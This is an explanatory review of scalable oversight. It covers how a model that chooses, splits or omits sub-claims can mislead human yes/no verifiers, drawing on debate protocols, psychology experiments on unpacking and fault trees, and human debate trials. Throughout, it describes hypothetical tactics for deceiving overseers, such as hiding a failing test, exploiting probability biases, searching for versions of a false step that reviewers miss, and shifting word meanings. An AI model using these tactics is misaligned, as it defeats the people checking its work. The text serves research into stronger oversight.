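# How a Model Can Frame Questions to Human Verifiers by Choosing and Splitting the Claims

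## Human checking of model-written sub-claims, and what fixed wording leaves open

A language model can defend an answer by breaking it into smaller statements, called sub-claims, and asking people, called human verifiers, to confirm them one at a time. This procedure belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people could not produce, or fully check, on their own. Even if every question must read "Is it true that X?" and the verifier may answer only yes or no, the model still decides which sub-claims to present, how finely to split the argument and what to leave out, and those decisions can change the verdict.

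People check a model's work in pieces because the whole can be too long or too hard for them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that must work out which laws a company broke from hundreds of pages of records. An expert could read them all, but that would be absurdly expensive for a single training label. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for advanced systems, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap in capability between system and overseer widens, and they want AI systems to help with the overseeing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that volume alone could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

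Having people check a model's answer by reading its own explanation seems to work badly. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to judge whether AI-generated answers were correct. Model-written explanations made them faster than the source document alone did, but also made them rely more on the answers and hurt their ability to spot the wrong ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in fact-checking, where an AI assistant's explanations, labels and confidence scores led to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A list of model-written sub-claims is an explanation split into parts, so checking it piece by piece may carry the same risk.

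Splitting a claim is meant to produce pieces small enough for people to judge for themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that comparing two entries in a schedule is easy, while a long proof read in one pass may exceed the reader's attention, knowledge or time. In their mathematical model, a person's reliability depends on the effort and mental load of each check. In one worked example, five small random checks of a matrix product met the error targets, while multiplying the matrices outright with the same total effort did not. However, the mental loads in that example are assumptions, and no human took part.

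### The tree and the rule for adding up answers

A decomposition is the set of sub-claims into which someone splits a claim, plus the way those sub-claims support it. It can be pictured as a tree, with the original claim as the root and its sub-claims below it, some of which have sub-claims of their own. Sub-claims that nobody splits further are leaves, and these go directly to human verifiers. An aggregation rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", then turns the answers on sub-claims into an answer on the root. If one of twenty leaves is false and the verifiers answer correctly, the first rule gives a "no" and the second gives a "yes". The second rule also allows a model to pad a weak argument with true but trivial sub-claims.

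The research organisation Ought (2020) tested a procedure of this kind with people in every role. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a root claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a small tree of sub-claims and supporting quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Participants then saw one step each, without the rest of the tree, and answered a fixed question such as "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?" They answered with a percentage, so the procedure is similar to yes/no checking but not identical. The tree counted as true only if every step passed, a rule Ought calls "weakest-link".

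Participants who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. With two-level trees, and with cut-offs tuned afterwards to keep false acceptances rare, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. This suggests some ability to separate true claims from false ones, but the result is fragile because people's judgments of the same step varied widely. Ought took a chosen percentile of the judgments for each step and compared it with a threshold. Three settings of percentile and threshold, applied to the same sub-claims and judgments, gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

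### Debate

When one model writes the whole tree, the procedure gives no one a reason to point out its weakest branch. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding an opponent. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. The honest debater truthfully defends the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defends a wrong one. The proposal relies on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. treat as an empirical question.

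"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about the beaches or about Hawaii. All the possible points and counterpoints would form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it. If both sides argue well, the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

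Recursive debate makes this narrowing an explicit rule. Each round picks one disputed sub-claim and splits it further, until a person can judge what is left. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of primes. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge tests that number for primality and otherwise only adds and subtracts. A range of about a million numbers takes twenty halvings.

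*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. One model, the coder, submits a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer says a certain function returns a wrong value, and the coder traces the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes one call to a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

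Counting primes is an easy case because the rule always splits the range down the middle, so Alice cannot choose the split. The parts also add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong. Irving and colleagues doubted that debate would work as smoothly when a judge must weigh several lines of evidence against each other. In ordinary language, a debater chooses the split, and a dishonest one can choose it so that neither side can locate the false part, which is known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. Researchers have also tried cross-examination, which puts questions to a separate copy of a debater that cannot see how the debate continued. Debate helps only if somebody takes the honest side, and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* objects that this is a strong assumption when one does not know whether to trust any model.

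### What the template removes

"Surely you agree that this thoroughly tested update is safe?" steers the respondent with both its leading form and its loaded description. Fixing the wording as "Is it true that X?" removes the leading form, but the model still writes X, so the loaded description is removed only if X must also be in plain words. If that is required too, allowing only yes or no answers prevents some further steering, such as coaxing a hesitant person from "perhaps" to "probably". However, a verifier who is 51% sure then gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure.

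The model still chooses which sub-claims to show the verifier, how finely to split the argument (the granularity), and which premises to leave implicit. The conclusion depends on these implicit premises, but no question mentions them.

This would matter less if the verifier wrote the list. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the human chooses what to check. An organiser who suspects a clash in a conference schedule picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If there is a clash, this check finds it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says. The guarantee fails when the model writes the list, because the organiser cannot pick a requirement that the model left out.

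### An invented example: "this software update is safe to install"

A system administrator who cannot read an update's code must decide whether to install it. A model claims that the update is safe and presents sub-claims to her in the fixed form. The aggregation rule is "all must be true". The case and its numbers are made up.

A model can mislead a verifier by choosing which claims to ask about. The update passed thirty-nine of forty tests and failed the one that restores a backup. The model asks only about the tests that passed. The administrator looks each one up, truthfully answers "yes" every time, and installs an update that will lose her data.

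Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two programs could influence a judge only by selecting evidence. Both programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to the judge, a third program that saw nothing else. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and neither could falsify a pixel. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when six pixels were picked at random. When the two opponents picked the six pixels, and each had to name a digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. So an honest selector can more than make up for a dishonest one, at least when the judge is an image classifier. But in the remaining games the dishonest side won using only true pixels, often by making a 5 look like an 8 or a 4 look like a 9. The administrator is worse off than that judge, because nobody selects evidence for the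 other side.

How finely the model splits a claim can change the verdict even when no failure is hidden. Suppose the update is safe only if twenty independent steps all work, and each is 95% likely to work. The administrator says "yes" to anything she thinks is more likely than not. If the model asks about each step separately, she says "yes" twenty times and the rule returns "safe", although the chance that all twenty work is only 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the model asks about all twenty steps in one question, she should say "no". If it asks about two bundles of ten, each has about a 60% chance of working, so she says "yes" to both and the rule again returns "safe".

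The chance that the whole argument holds depends heavily on whether the steps fail independently. With twenty steps that each have a 5% risk of failing, the whole is 95% likely to hold if the steps can only fail together, and certain to fail if no two can fail together. The administrator's answers are the same in every case, so no aggregation rule based only on those answers can distinguish the cases. Irving and colleagues noticed the same problem in debates about simulations with random noise, where a dishonest debater can pick the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable. For arguments built from several weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, which the yes/no format doesn't allow.

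Splitting a claim into more sub-claims can also get a true claim rejected. Suppose the update is fine, but the administrator wrongly rejects one true sub-claim in twenty. If her errors are independent and every sub-claim must be accepted, a sound twenty-step argument passes only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Zhang and colleagues note that each extra check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. A model could therefore get a good update blocked by insisting on many checks.

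The implicit premise is harder to see. Even if all forty tests pass and the model shows every one of them, nobody has asked whether the tests cover the code that changed. If they don't, the administrator has forty correct answers about parts of the program that the update never touched. *Reasoning-CV* (2025), a paper on automated fact-checking, notes that a bad split can lead to a wrong verdict even when every sub-claim is checked perfectly.

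One possible repair is to ask about the link as well: if all of these are true, is the update safe? Ought's participants faced that kind of question, and it did not reliably help. Ought examined nine false claims that its procedure had accepted. In eight of them judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence, and complicated steps also played a part in eight. One root claim held that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that he stressed the film's politics and that he was excited to see the film spread. They did not establish that he was glad to see its politics spread, and in fact he was glad about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not expose the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review and there was no sentence to quote. Nine trees, written by people and diagnosed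 by the researchers who ran the trial, are little evidence of how often this would happen with a model, but they do show that people can overlook a missing link even when asked about it. Participants also tended to judge claims true, with most average judgments above 50% even for false claims, and this tendency favours whoever writes the list.

### Wrong verdicts and slanted pictures

When the administrator installs a bad update, she is harmed by reaching a wrong verdict. A second, less obvious harm can occur even when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater proves it with evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, though many other sound proofs were available. The judge rules correctly but also forms a view about who is to blame, which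 was not under debate.

The same thing can happen with the update. Suppose it is safe and repairs forty faults in the old version, three of which one outside contractor introduced. The model needs only a few repairs to make its case, and it asks about those three. The administrator rightly installs the update, but she also now believes that the contractor is careless, and she may act on that belief when the next contract comes up.

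Holland and colleagues separate the two effects formally. A task objective scores what the procedure is meant to decide, in their case who wins the debate, and a latent objective scores some further effect of the exchange. They measure the latent objective by how much information about a side question reaches the verifier, which is weaker than showing that anyone's beliefs shift. An evaluation that counts correct verdicts measures only the task objective, so it would give the contractor case a perfect score, and an opponent looking for a false sub-claim would find none.

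## Experiments on people: how splitting or omitting parts changes a judgement

Since the 1970s, psychologists have divided the same question in different ways and compared people's answers. Their participants judged broken-down cars, causes of death and flea bites rather than a language model's arguments. But the experimenters made the same choices that a model makes when the wording is fixed, and several of those choices changed people's judgments even though the facts stayed the same.

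### Leaving parts out

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed students and car mechanics a tree for "a car fails to start". The full version had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and the last branch was "all other problems". People imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and divided them among the branches. Other groups did the same with three of the branches removed.

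Removing branches from the diagram doesn't change how often cars have those problems, so if the missing branches would have received 40 of the 100 cases, "all other problems" should grow by 40. Among the mechanics it grew by only about half that much, and among people who were not mechanics it grew by much less. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by the omission but still did not adjust fully.

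*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) compared three explanations for why people underrate the missing branches. The results point mainly to availability, meaning that causes the tree does not show are harder to think of. Ambiguity adds to the problem, since people can file a cause from a missing branch under one they can see. The third explanation, which the study tested by varying how credible the tree's cover story was, is that people might trust whoever drew the tree to have covered everything important. A warning about the tree's author should help if trust is the cause, but it does not bring the missing causes to mind. Telling the system administrator from the earlier example to distrust the model may therefore not help her much.

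These experiments are the best evidence from psychology on how a model's omissions affect a reviewer's judgement. If a model names six ways an update could fail and omits a seventh, a reviewer will probably give the seventh too little weight. The people in the experiments at least had a line for "everything else", which the administrator doesn't have in yes/no checking unless somebody adds one. However, the missing branches were only items in a list, so the experiments don't show how often people overlook an implicit premise.

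### Splitting a claim more finely

Fischhoff and colleagues also showed some people one branch split into two, covering the same problems. These people gave the two branches more total weight than others gave the single branch. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation for results like these. On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

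P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each. Unpacking a description, which means replacing it with a list of its parts, generally increases its support. To take invented numbers, suppose someone gives "he died of natural causes" a support of 6 and "he died of unnatural causes" a support of 4. The judged probability of natural causes is 6/10, or 60%. If the question reads "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes", support might rise to 8, and the probability becomes 8/12, or 67%. Unpacking the alternative into accidents, murder and other unnatural causes pushes the answer the other way.

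The theory also predicts that the two answers to a two-way question add up to 100%, while separate judgments of three or more parts add up to more than the whole. Tversky and Koehler's experiments supported these predictions. To check whether people were just taking the wording as a hint from the experimenter, they asked participants to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The experimenter had not chosen the number, so it could not be a hint, and the average estimates still added up to more than 100%.

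Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, replicated the basic effect in a preregistered experiment with 376 people. Everyone read that each person had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group then read about one type of flea that carried it, and another group read about seven types. They marked how likely infection was on a slider without numbers, which the experimenters scored from 0 to 100. The average was 56.2 with one type of flea and 61.1 with seven, although both groups had just read the same 58% figure. The paper cites earlier studies that found similar effects on judgments about patients' survival, financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts.

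So a model could make an update seem safer to the administrator by listing the ways it could turn out well and keeping the ways it could fail under one short heading, and every item on the list could be true. But a five-point shift on a slider would change a yes/no answer only for someone already close to the threshold, so these experiments do not show that unpacking often reverses verdicts.

### Which parts to name

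Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unpacking a category into atypical examples can lower a judgment rather than raise it. "Pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" includes every disease, but the examples draw attention away from common fatal diseases. Karmarkar and Kupor attribute such results to limits on attention and recall when a list names only some of the possibilities.

Karmarkar and Kupor's own experiments show a reversal even when the list is complete. A third group in the flea study saw all seven types, each with a percentage, adding up to 58. Their average judgment was 47.9, well below that of people who had read about a single flea. In another experiment, some people read that a medicine gives 70% of patients a headache by acting on one protein. Others read that it gives 70.001% a headache, with the extra 0.001% coming from a second protein. The second group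 saw a slightly higher risk but judged it lower, at 6.9 on a ten-point scale against the first group's 7.5. Karmarkar and Kupor think people do something closer to averaging the causes than to adding them up.

A model could exploit this by adding true claims about small risks. To play down a serious fault in the update, for example, it could add a sub-claim about another fault that affects one machine in 100,000.

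Support theory itself is also disputed. It requires the judged probabilities of the two answers to a two-way question to add up to exactly 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report totals that were sometimes above 100% and sometimes below. They proposed an extension of the theory to account for this. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that the choice of parts matters, but the direction of the effect depends on which parts a person sees and whether numbers come with them. A model could not rely on "more parts, more belief" as a general rule and would have to learn which lists work on which questions.

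### Steps that must all hold

Most unpacking experiments use lists in which any one item is enough, as when one kind of flea suffices for an infection. A model's argument often needs every step to hold. People misjudge such lists too. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between bets. One bet paid out if a single marble drawn from a bag with 50% red marbles was red. Another paid out only if all seven marbles drawn from a bag with 90% red were red, with the marble put back after each draw. Most people preferred the seven-draw bet, although it wins only 48% of the time (0.9^7). People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, although the seven-draw bet wins 52% of the time.

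In both cases people's estimates seem to stay too close to the probability of a single draw. This makes them overestimate the chance that every step in a chain of likely steps holds, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things happens. The underestimate is consistent with the unpacking results, because a person who sees a list of possible failures may think failure more likely than someone who sees no list, and still think it less likely than it is.

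In the earlier example of an update with twenty likely steps, the administrator should answer "no" to a single question about all of them. Bar-Hillel's bets suggest that she may answer "yes" anyway. Combining the steps into one question therefore doesn't reliably fix an argument that a model has split into plausible steps. The participants in these bets were given exact odds for marbles, though, while a person judging steps in a program also has to estimate the odds.

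### The pull towards equal shares

The number of possibilities listed can also change a judgment by itself. Analysts often ask an expert to assign probabilities to a set of events that do not overlap and together cover every case. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that the answers lean towards equal probabilities for all the events listed. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. This effect is called partition dependence because the answers depend on how the possibilities are divided.

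*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes such judgments as a weighted mix of the support for an event and an equal share for each listed outcome. If the equal share has a weight of 0.3 and the evidence alone would lead the administrator to put the chance of data loss at 10%, her answer depends on the list. With two entries, "data loss" and "no data loss", she says 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 22%. If data loss is one of ten entries, she says 10%. If the list has three kinds of data loss and one entry for everything else, her answers for the three kinds add up to about 30%. The weight of 0.3 is invented, but the direction of these changes follows from the model.

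Even a single sentence can suggest a partition. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, uses the example of whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week. One wording leads people to compare "hotter" with "not hotter", which suggests a one in two chance. Another leads them to think of the seven days that could be hottest, which suggests one in seven. Both wordings fit into "Is it true that X?", so the fixed template does not remove this influence.

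### When a model can look for human errors

Experimenters wrote all the questions in these studies to measure an effect, and they usually tested a few versions chosen beforehand. But if reviewers accept some ways of splitting an argument more readily than others, training a model to win their approval rewards those ways, even if the model has no concept of psychological bias. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how strongly a model could influence people. The effects might be larger after such training, or they might shrink when a reviewer sees the same trick many times.

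Suppose a reviewer catches a certain false step 98% of the time, and a model can present it in 100 different ways. If her errors on the different versions are independent, the chance that at least one version gets past her is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A model that can identify such a version will get the step past her much more often than her 2% error rate suggests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) likewise argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that agents are likely to make errors unlike human mistakes, which would make a reviewer's experience with human colleagues a poor guide.

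Asking more people helps against random errors. If five reviewers each err independently 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong less than 1% of the time. But more votes on the same question do not remove systematic errors. If all five reviewers misjudge chains of likely steps in the same way, the majority will be wrong too.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who co-wrote "AI safety via debate", took up this problem in 2025 in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He treats the human verifier as an oracle H that answers questions, possibly with some randomness. Asking a question enough times can correct for random noise, but correcting for systematic errors requires asking different questions. Irving assumes only that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, not that anyone knows which questions those are.

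He then changes the rules of debate. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. This lets him imitate any pattern of errors that the assumption allows. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds under every such pattern.

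Suppose Alice claims the updated system can restore a backup, and her only evidence is one test log. Bob marks the question about the log and wins. If she also has a trial on another machine and an independent audit, each of which would be enough on its own, he has to mark questions about all three to win. The rule favours claims with several separate lines of support, so a true claim with only one will lose.

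A commenter on the post raised a more serious objection. Suppose the dispute is about whether one particular computer program will ever stop running, and μ spreads its weight evenly over questions about all programs. Only a tiny fraction of those questions are relevant to this program. If Bob can choose his rule after he sees the topic, he can mark all the relevant questions, and no amount of redundancy will help Alice. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with. The replies suggest spending more on some questions by using larger, more expert teams, then comparing the results. They also suggest raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little, which the reply calls not "amazing".

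### Which questions the error rate covers

The whole scheme depends on μ. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters put to them. If people are wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions, debaters could learn to ask only the 10,000 that people get wrong, and the error rate in the debate would be 100%. A good score on a general test of human judgment therefore gives little assurance that people will judge well when a model chooses the questions.

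Developers can observe the questions that trained debaters ask, so they can sample from that distribution, but they may not know the natural distribution of questions. For either distribution, the claim that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions is still an assumption.

Bob also cannot write out his rule in full, because it has to cover every question that the debate might reach. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. For each question, someone asks Cliff whether to reject it and then resets him to the saved state, so his answers cannot drift as the debate goes on. Sampling questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. This method borrows from cross-examination, but it requires Cliff to have worked out a great deal in advance. Building him up step by step might be easier, but questions in different branches of an argument can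 overlap, and Irving does not know how to divide the permitted rejections among the branches.

### Counting the evidence from fallible checks

Zhang and colleagues deal with human error differently. They put a limit on each round of checking and calculate how many successful checks a person needs before accepting a claim. Their calculation uses two bounds:

- q is the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly.
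- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

A false claim is sure to fail only if the check would expose it and the person does the check properly. The chance of both is at least c(1 − q), so the chance that a false claim passes is at most 1 − c(1 − q). This is the exact chance in the worst case, where every botched check counts as a pass.

The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by this number after each pass. She rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk stays at or below δ however the model adapts its answers. The evidence value only controls how often the procedure accepts false claims, and is not the probability that the claim is true.

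Suppose the administrator accepts a 5% risk of installing a bad update. She has a randomised test that exposes a bad update half the time, and she carries it out correctly 95% of the time. A bad update then passes one test with a probability of at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525. She needs to require five passes, because 0.525^4 is about 0.076 and 0.525^5 is about 0.040. If the model always answers adequately, a good update passes all five with a probability of at least 0.95^5, or about 77%. The table gives this case and three variations.

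| Chance that a correct check exposes a bad update | Chance that she does the check correctly | Passes needed | Chance that a good update is accepted (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 1/4 | 95% | 12 | 54% |
| 1/10 | 95% | 31 | 20% |

The last row applies when she draws one requirement at random from a list of ten and the update violates only one of them. A check this weak needs many repetitions, so she might reject most good updates.

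These figures assume that the model does not choose the checks. If it does, nothing guarantees that a false claim could fail any of them, so q is 1 and a pass adds no evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise for reviewers who want to follow up on the model's answers. In each round the administrator could toss a coin, run her randomised test on heads and pursue whatever looks suspicious on tails. Even if the follow-up questions catch nothing, each round still has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing a bad update, as in the third row. She would need seven more passes than if she ran the randomised test every round.

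The value of c is harder to defend, because it has to hold for every answer the model might give, including answers designed to confuse. Suppose the administrator measured c as 95% on ordinary updates, but the model has learned to present its answers so that she checks only 40% of them correctly. A bad update can then pass each test with a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, and all five with a probability of about 33%, rather than the 4% she calculated. If the model finds a presentation that she always gets wrong, c is zero, and she learns nothing about the update however many tests she runs.

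## Reports from debates between people: misleading breakdowns and cross-examination

In 2019 and 2020 a team at OpenAI studied what happens when a skilled person tries to win an argument with a wrong answer. Experts debated physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics, and unlike the psychologists who asked about fault trees and flea bites, they were trying to win. When a dishonest expert found a way to do so, the team changed the rules and tried again. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the first half-year of this work, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) describes where it stood in December 2020.

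These are case reports, not controlled trials. In 2019 the team tested its rules mostly on its own members and contractors, and in one debate Barnes argued both sides herself. Neither report gives the number of debates or the share of correct verdicts, and neither compares a new rule with the old one on the same questions. The reports are good evidence that certain tricks can work on attentive judges, but weak evidence of how often the tricks work or how well the new rules stop them.

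### Physics questions and lay judges

The debaters stood in for future AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that a physicist paid according to how good her answers look to a layperson has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect answers. A model trained on the approval of laypeople would have the same incentive. Rules that reward human experts for honesty might therefore work for models too.

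In the first debates, two people took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers read the result. The team planned to compare these workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen nothing and people who had read a single explanation, right or wrong. The workers tended to rush, but smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a question didn't decide reliably either. The team then dropped the statistical comparison and aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

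The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly show what the toy does, but none of the debaters could easily explain why. For some other questions, building the dishonest case revealed a second reasonable answer. The team later added a "question-definer", a person who could explain what a problem meant but saw neither its answer nor the debate. It also began screening judges, who had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

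### Evasion

In free-text debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid giving a definite answer. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater understood the question but asked what "density varying" meant, and then asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Both sides often just repeated the most persuasive part of their case.

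The remedy was recursive debate, which forces both sides to narrow the dispute to one sub-claim. Under the 2019 rules, each debater supported a position with two to four claims, within a total of 250 characters. Each then listed objections to the other's argument, and the other debater conceded or challenged each objection. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The debate ended when no challenged objection remained or it reached a maximum depth, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

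In another version, a random draw decided which debater chose the next branch. A dishonest debater could then keep returning to the same question, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. Barnes and Christiano's solution was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose a branch.

The judge also had to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. Any claim that both sides accepted therefore counted as true, and anyone caught in a lie lost. The assumption may be false, but the rules only need to make honesty beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time, because honesty is then the best strategy. Barnes and colleagues worried that this might not be enough for training, because if both models lie and the judge doesn't reliably favour the one that lies less, training won't push either towards honesty. A commenter replied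 that the model that lies more would tend to get caught first, which would push both somewhat towards honesty.

### True claims in a misleading breakdown

Recursion works if a wrong argument contains a false claim that the honest debater can pick out. But dishonest debaters often broke the problem down in the wrong way, using claims that were individually true but still led to the wrong answer. If they presented their breakdown persuasively and the honest debater could only attack it, the honest debater tended to do badly.

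An invented breakdown for a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside could use three claims: the bubble takes up space below the waterline, melting lets the air out, and air that has escaped no longer takes up space in the water. All three are true, and they suggest that the water level falls, but it stays the same. The cube displaces its own weight of water, and once melted it fills exactly that volume, because the ice that stood above the surface makes up for the lost bubble. The breakdown never mentions that ice, so an opponent who may only dispute one of the three claims has no false claim to challenge.

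The team responded with two changes. First, they made the debate symmetrical, so both sides wrote at the same time, had to build their own arguments, and could attack each other's. The judge would then see a breakdown based on weight next to the one based on air. Second, they added a question to each round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" If the claims are true but don't support the conclusion, the honest debater can move the debate to this question and explain why.

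Ought's participants often missed such gaps, but Ought's second expert could only quote from the film review. A debater can describe in plain words what is missing, which should make the gap easier to notice, although Barnes and Christiano don't measure whether it does. In the earlier example, a debater could tell the system administrator that her forty correct answers were about tests that never touched the changed code.

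Barnes and Christiano also switched from asking whether a claim was true to having debaters argue about which of two answers to a question was better. "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false when France has no king. The template "Is it true that X?" doesn't let a verifier compare answers, and a verifier who has to answer yes or no may accept a claim whose hidden assumption is false.

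### Claims that change their meaning

Narrowing the debate to one claim revealed another problem. In 250 characters, debaters often couldn't say exactly what they meant, and a dishonest one could choose a meaning later. Suppose a dishonest debater argues, "X is true, and X implies Y, so Y is true". X has two possible meanings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y, and one that implies Y but is false. The debater uses the first meaning if the opponent disputes that X is true, and the second if the opponent disputes that X implies Y. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

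One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, and that stays the same.

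The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but the judge would have to compare statements from different rounds about an unfamiliar concept. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably. They expected the problem to get worse with harder subjects, because a small piece taken out of an argument loses the context that gives its words a definite meaning. Judges can't just penalise vague statements either, since honest debaters make them too.

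### How cross-examination works

Cross-examination, the team's remedy, lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. With language models, the procedure would run as follows:

1. When a model makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the model as it is at that moment.
2. The opponent later puts a question about the statement to the copy, in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. It doesn't know how the debate continued or which sub-claim the debaters chose to pursue.
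4. The opponent may show the question and the answer to the judge as part of an argument.

Cross-examination takes place outside the main debate, so it uses the judge's time only if somebody quotes from it. Shah and colleagues describe a version in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the current debate and asks it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false.

An example from Barnes and colleagues about counting primes shows why the saved copy matters. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater says there are five: three up to 5, and two "between 5 and 10". The first part is correct. The second is correct if "between" includes 5, but then 5 is counted twice. If "between" excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but the second part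 contains only one prime, 7.

Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can wait to see which claim the opponent disputes before defining "between". The dishonest debater can say it includes 5 if the opponent disputes the claim about two primes, and excludes 5 if the opponent disputes the addition. With cross-examination, the honest debater first asks the saved copy what "between 5 and 10" means. In the example, the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then disputes the claim about two primes, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the addition.

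If the dishonest debater fixes every meaning in advance, the opponent can therefore find the part that is false under those meanings. If the debater leaves the meanings open, copies may give answers that contradict what the debater says later, and the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask a copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the conclusion about spilling doesn't follow. If it says both, the honest debater can point out that the air escapes rather than sinking lower.

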